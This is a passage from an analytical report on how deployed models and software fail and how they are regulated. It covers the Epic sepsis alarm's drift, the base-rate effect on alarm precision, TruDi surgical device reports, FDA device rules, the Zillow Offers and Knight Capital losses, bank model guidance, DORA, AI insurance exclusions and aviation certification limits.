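The nurses were right about the number of alerts, which rose by 43 percent although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. Cancelled operations kept healthier people at home, which explains part of the increase in the share of patients with alerts, but it cannot explain all of it. Even if nobody who stayed away would have triggered an alert, there would have been 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients, or 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients or from a model that responded badly to the new disease.

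The study could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not measure accuracy. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a case of concept drift. One of them chaired the committee that switched the model off, so they knew its reasons, but their letter gives no figures on accuracy either. Some alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 patients were often dangerously ill. Wong, Cao and colleagues add that even correct alerts might have been of little use because hospitals had designed their response to them for bacterial infections.

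Switching off the alerts was a simple form of graceful degradation. Doctors and nurses went back to looking for sepsis without the software, as they had done before 2018. This required staff who complained and a committee with the authority to act, but no new technology. The hospital probably lost little, because the model had added so little. A more accurate alarm would be harder to give up, and staff who had come to rely on one might be less practised at noticing sepsis themselves.

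The shutdown wasn't permanent. Michigan was using the original model for live alerts again before it changed to the second version in November 2024.

### Drift without any change in the model

An alarm can get worse even if the software stays the same and each kind of patient looks exactly as before. All it takes is for the disease to become rarer. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the alarm catches, and specificity is the share of healthy ones that it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease. Then

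share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

A hypothetical sepsis alarm has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. A hospital first uses it in a ward where 10 percent of patients develop sepsis, then in one where 2 percent do.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
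| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 47% | 14% |

A nurse who answers an alarm finds sepsis about half the time in the first ward, but only about one time in seven in the second. Nurses in the second ward may reasonably start to answer alarms more slowly, which would make the 16 true alarms much less useful. For 47 percent of alarms to be true, as in the first ward, the alarm would have to produce only 18 false alarms instead of 98, which requires a specificity of about 98 percent. Raising the threshold would bring the specificity closer to this, but the alarm would then miss more of the 20 patients who have sepsis.

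The change is easy to overlook because sensitivity, specificity and AUROC all stay the same. Dutta and colleagues note that AUROC does not depend on how common sepsis is. A hospital that monitors only these figures would see a stable model while its nurses were losing confidence in it. The share of alarms that are correct is a better measure to monitor, although someone has to establish which patients had sepsis.

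Other changes affect the model's accuracy directly. Finlayson and colleagues group them into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. One model for detecting hip fractures relied on which X-ray machine had taken the picture, so buying new machines could make it less accurate. A routine update to the records system can alter the meaning of a variable that a model uses. When a celebrity announces a diagnosis, people with milder symptoms or none may ask for tests. The software can also change how its users work. Radiologists came to rely too much on a program for reading mammograms and became worse at finding disease.

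Slow drift over many years can be fairly mild. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, researchers applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the paper estimates one additional missed case and seven additional false alarms. One more miss among 11 patients is serious, but it took most of a decade to develop. A method for adapting the model to unlabelled new data missed about as many cases as a model trained in the ordinary way on data up to 2016, so regular retraining may be enough for such drift.

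### The second version of Epic's model

Epic released a replacement in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, Epic said, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had each tuned it first. It performed better than the original at every site. When the researchers set each model to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alerts were true, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84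 for the original.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The last two columns show why a hospital can't just copy another's settings. A threshold of 35 suits MetroHealth but would miss many more cases at the Michigan hospital, which needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share. The table also shows a real case of the prevalence effect. MetroHealth's model ranked patients better than Oregon's, but a smaller share of its alerts were true because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. With the same sensitivity and specificity but Oregon's prevalence, about half of MetroHealth's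 alerts would have been true.

The improved model still cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, and the researchers had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in that hour with no result available. In Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases. The published accuracy therefore does not apply to some patients who were ill on arrival. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within the next 12 hours.

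Testing an alarm already in use is also difficult because its alerts can affect the results. The study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the new version.

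Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent test. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, the model scored patients during 198,494 visits between March and August 2024, but no clinician saw the scores. At one balanced threshold, it caught 82 percent of the cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours, and 11 percent of the alerts were true. The researchers found no drift during the study. However, the test covered only five and a half months without a pandemic, so it provides little evidence of how the model would perform in another spring like 2020.

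The same study applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the one used to train the model, and 0.85 under one designed for public health statistics. If a hospital changed its definition, the measured performance could change as much as it might after a real change in the patients.

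When the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis, the AUROC under the training definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The second version is clearly better than the first, but its accuracy still comes partly from patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Neither study measured whether the alarm saves lives, which would take a trial comparing patients' outcomes with and without the alerts.

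### TruDi, a surgical device with added machine learning

TruDi is a navigation system for operations on the nose and sinuses. It shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head, close to the brain, the eyes and the arteries that supply them. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

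The device had then been on sale for about three years, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events since the change. According to these unconfirmed reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the cases allegedly involved wrong information about the position of the instruments. The fluid that surrounds the brain reportedly leaked from one patient, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another's skull.

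Two patients suffered strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and both have sued in Texas. One, operated on in June 2022, had part of her skull removed to make room for swelling. The other patient's lawsuit claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology and used AI as a marketing tool. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, and both cases were still pending in February 2026.

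The increase in reports looks dramatic. Eight reports in three years is fewer than three a year, while 100 in about four years is 25 a year, or roughly nine times as many. But

number of reports = operations × problems per operation × share of problems that someone reports.

If surgeons used TruDi three times as often after 2021 and were three times as likely to report a problem, the number of reports would rise ninefold with no change in safety. Reuters does not give the number of operations, so readers cannot calculate a rate from its account. Several reports may also describe the same event, and many problems go unreported. The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail and cannot establish blame.

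Establishing whether the AI caused the injuries is even harder. Sinus surgery can injure arteries and the base of the skull without any AI, so some injuries would have occurred anyway. A position error might also come from the parts of TruDi that track the instruments, rather than from the machine-learning software that recognises anatomy. The two strokes are not entirely independent evidence, because the same surgeon, who was a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations. Investigators would need to compare the displayed position with the true one in recordings of each operation, if they exist, and run the same data through the older software.

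None of this rules out a fault in the device. The pattern is a good reason to investigate, and the lawsuits may make public evidence that is now under a court's protective order. If the software is at fault, the case will resemble the A320's faulty update more than drift, because the manufacturer changed a working product.

Other reports collected by Reuters show how uncertain the raw numbers are. At least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 concerned products on the FDA's list of AI devices, but only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen of the reports were claims that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one such event. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has the recordings, which are not public.

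### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls are firmer evidence than reports, because a recall means that a company or the FDA has accepted that something needs correcting. In a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined recalls of FDA-authorised AI devices. According to Reuters, they found that 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls, and that 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

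The timing of the recalls suggests that many of the defects were present from the start. Drift usually takes time to build up, as in the intensive-care example, whereas a product recalled after a few months probably had a fault that better testing could have found. This supports stricter checks before sale more than research into adaptation. The evidence is limited, however, because the recall counts treat minor software corrections and dangerous failures alike, and include problems with cables or displays as well as with the AI. Companies may also find faults sooner in software than in other equipment because software is easier to examine and update.

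### What the FDA requires before and after sale

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I contains simple products such as bandages, class II contains moderate-risk devices, and class III includes devices that keep people alive, such as pacemakers. A class III device normally needs full approval, which requires the manufacturer to provide scientific evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective.

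Most class II devices that need a review go through an easier procedure called 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A device with low or moderate risk and no suitable predecessor can take a third route, called De Novo, and later products can then cite it as their predecessor.

Clearance by similarity saves time and works reasonably well for a new version of a surgical clamp. It is less convincing for a learned model, because two programs can have the same purpose and similar average accuracy but fail on different patients, and comparing their intended uses will not reveal this. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers of AI devices often cite earlier products that had no AI. Most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients before sale.

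Updating a device is also a problem, because a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. This discourages manufacturers from retraining a model that has begun to drift. Since December 2022, US law has therefore allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. This "predetermined change control plan" sets out what the company may change, how it will test each change and what result the test must show. The maker of a sepsis alarm could, for instance, retrain it every year on data from newer patients without a new application, as long as it stayed within the agreed limits. Such plans make adaptation easier, but they cover only changes that the company foresaw, so an unexpected event such as COVID-19 could still require changes outside the plan.

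Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. The manufacturer must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals have their own reporting duties. These rules work much better for a device that breaks during an operation than for an alarm that slowly deteriorates, because a patient whose sepsis the software missed looks like any other patient with sepsis, and nobody may suspect the software. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, but the request created no new requirements.

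The agency also has fewer specialists for this work. Former employees said that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit were laid off or left in early 2025, and that the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The unit's scientists tried to "break" models by testing them in varied clinical situations and checked whether performance fell over time, much as resilience researchers recommend. By Reuters' count, the FDA has authorised at least 1,357 AI devices, double the total at the end of 2022. A spokesman for the health department said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

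### Clinical software outside the rules

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from FDA oversight, including programs for administration, general wellness and storing records. It also exempts certain software that advises health professionals, if the software does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its advice. This exemption can cover a program that lists treatment guidelines for a patient's diagnosis, but not one that finds tumours on a scan.

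A sepsis alarm is close to the boundary of what counts as a medical device. It advises professionals and mostly reads ordinary records, but a nurse with a few minutes to respond can hardly check how hundreds of decision trees produced a score. The FDA's 2022 guidance therefore treated software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device. However, guidance is not binding law, and Epic's first model had already been in use for about four years. According to the 2021 Michigan study, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation, such tools spread because federal regulation was loose and they were easy to add to a records system.

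In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on advisory software. It said it did not intend to enforce its device requirements against some programs that offer a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions for exemption. This is sensible for simple advice, since a list of pointless alternatives helps nobody, but it also leaves more of the checking to hospitals.

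Finlayson and colleagues recommend much of such checking. A hospital can run a new model silently at first, set up a committee with the power to switch it off, and give staff an easy way to report results that don't make sense. None of this requires new science, and Michigan's response in 2020 shows that it can work within weeks. But each hospital needs the staff and data to do it, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without first testing them on their own patients.

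## Financial losses: Zillow Offers, Knight Capital and the rules for bank models

A company that overpays for houses has to report the loss, whereas a hospital may never learn which patients a drifting model has harmed. Zillow, an American property website, lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 on houses it had bought with the help of price forecasts. Knight Capital, a stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a fault in software that used no AI. Nobody was physically hurt in either case, but both show how quickly losses can build up before people act, which matters for the rules on bank models.

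### How price forecasts led to house purchases

Zillow's best-known product is the Zestimate, a computer estimate of what a home is worth today. In April 2018 the company began buying homes through a service called Zillow Offers. It paid the owner in cash, made repairs and resold the home.

*Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an order by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit by Zillow investors, describes how the investors say Zillow priced homes. An owner who liked the Zestimate asked for an offer, and a pricing expert adjusted the estimate. Computer models then predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in that time. From February 2021, Zillow skipped the expert in some markets and based its initial offer on the Zestimate.

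In simplified form,

offer = V × (1 + g) − c,

where V is the home's current value, g is the expected price change until resale, and c covers costs and the planned profit. For a home worth $400,000, with g at 6 percent and c at $30,000, the offer is $394,000. If prices then rise by only 2 percent, the company should have offered $378,000. It has overpaid by $16,000 even though it knew exactly what the home was worth on the day.

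Zillow often didn't know that either. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65 percent for homes listed for sale and 7.26 percent for other homes. The expert's visit presumably reduced such errors, and errors that differ from house to house mostly cancel out. If they are independent and typically about 10 percent, their average over 10,000 homes is typically only about 0.1 percent. An error in g does not cancel out, because a market slowdown affects nearly every house at once.

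The company had little room for such errors. Fortune (2021) quotes Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, as saying that the business depended on accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. Another executive told investors in September 2021 that Zillow wanted to stay within 2 percentage points of its target result per home, or about $7,750 on an average resale price of $387,600. Zillow had made nearly 6 percent per home in the spring quarter, and the same executive attributed a good part of that to rising prices.

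### The losses of 2021

According to the investors, the models had underestimated price growth in early 2021, so Zillow missed its buying targets. In June the company announced a new version of the Zestimate that reacted faster to market trends. House prices rose more slowly in the second half of the year, and a model that had just adjusted to a boom could easily have overestimated their growth.

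Zillow bought 9,680 homes between July and September 2021 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 18 October it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, and on 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers. In that day's results, it wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter.

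| Zillow in 2021 | |
|---|---|
| Write-down of homes, full year | $407.9 million |
| Loss before tax in the Homes segment | $881.5 million |
| The same segment's loss in 2020 | $320.3 million |
| Restructuring and impairment costs of the closure | $71.2 million |
| Planned job cuts | about 25% of staff |

KSL's *Zillow to exit its home buying business, cut 25% of staff* reports cuts of about 2,000 jobs. The write-down was less than half of the segment's loss, and the segment had already lost a lot of money in 2020, so better forecasts alone might not have made it profitable.

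The $304 million write-down comes to about $31,400 for each home bought in the third quarter, or 8 percent of the average resale price. This is roughly four times the margin Zillow had allowed, but it overstates the error in the price forecasts because the write-down also includes the cost of selling the homes.

### Drift or bad buying decisions?

Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices. If he is right, this was concept drift, meaning that a house with the same features had a different price a few months later. The errors went in both directions, which supports his explanation. The models reportedly forecast too little price growth early in the year and then too much. In November the company was too pessimistic. Its estimates implied total write-downs of up to $569 million, but the actual figure was $407.9 million.

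The investors blame the company's managers, who they allege raised offers above what the algorithm and the pricing experts had indicated, under a programme called Project Ketchup. Zillow had set a target of buying 5,000 homes a month by 2024 and was behind its competitors. The 2022 order gives the average increase in offers as 4 to 8 percent. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), a later order by the same court, gives a maximum of 7 percent and adds that purchases more than doubled in one quarter.

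On a home worth $387,600, an extra 4 to 8 percent is $15,500 to $31,000. That would account for between half and nearly all of the write-down per home, so the allegation is a serious alternative to drift as an explanation. But the increases may also have been an honest attempt to correct forecasts that had been too low, made just as the market turned. Zillow said in its annual report that it overpaid "unintentionally". The court has let most of the claims proceed as a class action but has not ruled on whether they are true. In August 2026 Zillow was still asking the Supreme Court to review the class certification, in *Zillow v. Jaeger* (2026).

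Slow renovation made matters worse because the error in a price forecast grows the longer a sale is delayed. If a model overestimates growth by one percentage point a month, the error is about 3 percent after three months and 6 percent after six. Zillow blamed the slow work on shortages of labour and materials, while the investors say that it cut contractors' pay until many of them refused the work. Limited capacity explains Zillow's low sales that quarter better than it explains the write-down, which the company attributed to the prices it had paid.

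A buyer can also overpay on average with a model that is right on average, because sellers choose which offers to accept. Suppose a company makes 300 offers, a third of them 5 percent too low, a third correct and a third 5 percent too high:

| Offer | Offers made | Share accepted | Homes bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too low | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Correct | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 5% too high | 100 | 60% | 60 |

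Although the average offer is correct, the company overpays by an average of 2.5 percent on the houses it buys, which is more than Zillow's margin. Economists call this the winner's curse. It occurs in every market, so it cannot by itself explain why a profitable spring turned into a disastrous summer. Rising house prices probably hid the overpayment at first. The winner's curse also makes drift more expensive, because more sellers accept when forecasts become too high, so the company buys more houses as its forecasts get worse.

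The slowdown probably caused much of the forecasting error, while the push for growth determined how many houses the error applied to. Research on drift could help with the forecasts, although nobody can reliably predict when a boom will end. A cap on unsold homes would have limited the loss whatever caused the error. At $31,400 per home, the loss on 3,000 homes would be about $94 million, compared with $304 million on 9,680.

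### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, traces the firm's loss to an update of the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program followed hand-written rules and did not learn from data, but its failure shows how speed can turn a small fault into a large loss before people can act.

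The program still contained an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, so the old function would no longer stop when an order was filled. They did not retest it. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

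When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran the old function and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 397 million shares. The firm was left with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

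Staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. Returning to an earlier version is normally a sensible response to a bad update, and Airbus did this for the A320, but it is only safe if somebody knows that the earlier version works.

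The SEC (2013) fined Knight Capital $12 million, about 2.6 percent of what the firm had already lost. It found that a written procedure for double-checking the software installation could have prevented the event. Such a check would have cost even less than the A320 repair.

### How fast the losses grew

If a fault costs r dollars a minute and lasts t minutes, the loss is roughly r × t. Designers can try to reduce r or t.

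| | Zillow Offers | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 92 days (third quarter of 2021) | about 45 minutes |
| Loss | $304 million write-down | more than $460 million |
| Average loss per minute | about $2,300 | about $10 million |
| Direct evidence of the error | resale prices, months later | e-mails before trading began |
| Possible limit | cap on unsold homes | automatic stop at a set exposure |

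Knight Capital's loss grew more than 4,000 times as fast as Zillow's. If a person had taken five minutes to understand the problem and disconnect the system, the firm would still have lost about $50 million. Only an automatic limit could have been fast enough. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate that day, the positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Staff instead had to watch a monitoring screen that did not display the limits.

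Zillow had plenty of time to act but little direct evidence, because the first resale prices arrived months after the first purchases. At its summer pace, the company bought nearly 10,000 homes in three months. It could have watched the prices of comparable homes while it waited, or slowed its buying until enough resales had confirmed the forecasts. A cap on purchases limits a slow loss much as an automatic stop limits a fast one, and neither requires anyone to find the cause first.

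These limits are much simpler than a better model, which counts against the argument for resilience research. A firm can also set them based on how much it can afford to lose, without knowing how its software might fail. However, a cap would have slowed Zillow in a good market too, and an overcautious trading limit can block legitimate orders.

### The 2026 guidance on bank models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, detect money laundering and estimate how much they could lose in a recession. On 17 April 2026 three US regulators replaced the 2011 document that had been their main advice on such models. The Federal Reserve calls the old document SR 11-7 and the new one SR 26-2.

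The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that a bank normally validate a model before using it. Validation includes checking whether the design and assumptions make sense and comparing the model's outputs with what happened. If an urgent business need forces the bank to use the model before then, the bank should consider limiting its use or watching the results more closely. Once the model is in use, the bank should monitor whether it still works as customers, products, data or market conditions change. If the model gets worse, the bank may need to adjust or replace it.

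The guidance warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk, and using a Zestimate to set an offer is different from using it to inform a website visitor. The guidance also lists "overlays", or adjustments to a model's output, as a legitimate response to poor performance. But Project Ketchup allegedly used overlays to buy more houses, so a reviewer would need to know why managers had adjusted the output as well as by how much.

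However, the guidance would not have applied to either company. Zillow Offers was not a bank. Knight Capital was a broker, and its program followed fixed rules; the guidance excludes such programs from its definition of a model.

The regulators expect the rules for bank models to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though they may be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. The rules cover conventional machine learning but not generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The regulators say they excluded both because they are new and changing rapidly. Banks are to choose suitable controls for them under their general risk management.

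The document also states that supervisors will not criticize banks for ignoring it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or engage in unsafe practices.

SR 11-7 was not binding law either, and rules adopted in 2021 already said that supervisors should not criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The new text therefore changes the practical advice more than the legal position. SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year, whereas the new text lets the timing depend on the model and its risks. SR 11-7 also defined a model more broadly and did not focus on banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdraws the handbook chapter on the subject.

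There is a reasonable case for the lighter approach, because a small bank gains little from an annual review of a model that predicts how much cash its branches need, and the experts who write that review could spend the time on riskier models. Excluding agentic AI is harder to defend. An agent that can place orders or move money may combine Zillow's problem with Knight Capital's, because it acts on learned predictions at machine speed. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, but such a request collects comments and does not impose duties.

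### Binding rules in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. National authorities can penalise firms that break it. It covers computer systems in general, so generative and agentic AI systems are not exempt.

DORA requires firms to record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems. Most firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year, and firms that authorities select must also undergo realistic simulated attacks at least every three years. A firm must send its first notification of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

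Proper checks of this kind would probably have caught the missed server at Knight Capital. They would have been much less useful against Zillow's losses, because DORA is mainly about whether systems stay secure and keep running, and a model can forecast house prices wrongly on servers that work properly. The American guidance deals with wrong forecasts more directly, but it is not binding on banks.

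Binding rules do not ensure adequate controls either. Knight Capital was already subject to an SEC rule that required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. According to the SEC's order, when the firm reviewed its compliance, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order program failed. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after using test data in live trading. It fixed that problem but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere, much as Waymo's repairs seem to have covered only the situations its engineers had already seen.

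### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a financial reason to judge these risks carefully, and in 2025 and 2026 some chose to avoid them. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one keeps the cover for bodily injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals.

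Other insurers sell cover for AI that performs badly. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for liabilities that arise when an AI system performs worse than expected, including when it deteriorates gradually. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered performance guarantees for AI since 2018. Both assess the system before they insure it, so a developer needs evidence of how well it works.

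Insurance against model failures is hard to price when many customers use the same model. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected cost is still $10 million, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that the insurer will owe $1 billion. In the second case, the insurer has to keep much more money in reserve and charge for it, or refuse the business.

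Research on how often failures spread across customers could make this risk cheaper to insure. The exclusions are weak evidence about safety-critical AI, because insurers can exclude a risk when they lack data as well as when they expect heavy losses. Verisk's wording also targets systems that create content, so it would probably not apply to a car's pedestrian detector or a hospital's sepsis score.

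## Aircraft: what certification asks of machine learning

A manufacturer cannot deliver an airliner until a regulator has approved the design. Approval depends partly on numerical limits, such as the requirement that a failure that could destroy the aircraft occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a system for long enough to show this, so regulators also examine how engineers designed and checked it. The regulators' methods assume that people wrote the software line by line, which makes them hard to apply to machine learning.

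### How severity sets the target

Engineers first work out what would happen if each function of the aircraft failed. European and US guidance for large airliners grades these failures by the severity of their effects and limits how probable each grade may be. The grade also determines the development assurance level (DAL), aviation's version of an integrity level.

| Failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
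|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1 billion | A |

A fifth level, E, covers functions whose failure has no effect on safety. Under the guidance, a catastrophic failure must also not result from any single fault, however unlikely that fault is.

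The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Airliners used to have a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, which leaves one failure per billion flight hours for each.

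A DAL sets how much checking the software needs rather than a failure rate, because software does not wear out. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from records of worn pumps, but software fails when its design handles a situation wrongly. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 26 objectives at DAL D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer has to carry out more of the checks.

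### Why testing cannot prove the target

By the rule of three, it takes 3 billion hours without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would need about 137 years and would carry passengers throughout the test.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined possible ways around this problem. Developers could extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix bugs, but they would need similarly long tests to check the extrapolation. Alternatively, several teams could write separate versions of the program and let the versions vote. This would work very well if the versions failed independently. But Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot simply assume independence, and that measuring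 it precisely enough takes about as long as testing the whole system. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million test cases, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also writing in 1993, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. Suppose that every failure rate λ seems equally plausible before a test, and that the system then runs for t hours without failing. The probability density of λ is now t·e^(−λt). For a given λ, the chance of surviving another s hours is e^(−λs). Averaging over all values of λ gives

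chance of surviving s more hours = ∫ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t ÷ (t + s).

A system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is still about 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a good development method or a record with similar products can add confidence, but not enough to cover the several powers of ten between what testing can show and a failure chance of one in a billion per hour. A test of realistic length can convince people that a system meets that figure only if they were nearly convinced before the test started.

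These arguments apply to all software, including the conventional programs that have flown on airliners for decades. Aviation relies on strict development methods instead, and airliners' safety record suggests that they work well. But nobody has shown that following DO-178C leads to a particular failure rate, and approved software can still contain a dangerous weakness, as the A320 recall suggests.

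### Why DO-178C fits learned models badly

Under DO-178C, developers specify what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that engineers examine how the software handles equipment failures, invalid inputs and poor sensor data.

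Suppose one requirement is that a warning must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the altitude with 500, run tests at 499 and 501 feet, and question any code that doesn't implement a requirement.

People cannot interpret the weights of a neural network that finds runways in camera images, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A reviewer therefore cannot link a requirement such as "recognise a wet runway" to particular weights.

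Another problem is that DO-178C uses coverage, the share of the code that the tests have exercised, to judge how thorough testing was. In an ordinary program, a branch that no test has reached may hide an error. But a neural network does much the same multiplications and additions for every image, so, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out, a single test can reach 100 percent coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other images.

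Developers also have to move the trained network from a powerful computer to a smaller one on the aircraft. If the smaller computer rounds numbers differently, a score just above the threshold for "runway" may fall just below it, so they have to check the network again after the move.

A network that no longer learns can be made to give the same answer to the same image every time on the same computer. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European committee writing a standard for AI in aviation, is therefore misleading about such networks when it describes AI as fundamentally non-deterministic. The difficulty is predicting a network's answer to an image that nobody has tested.

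### EASA's steps for a learned model

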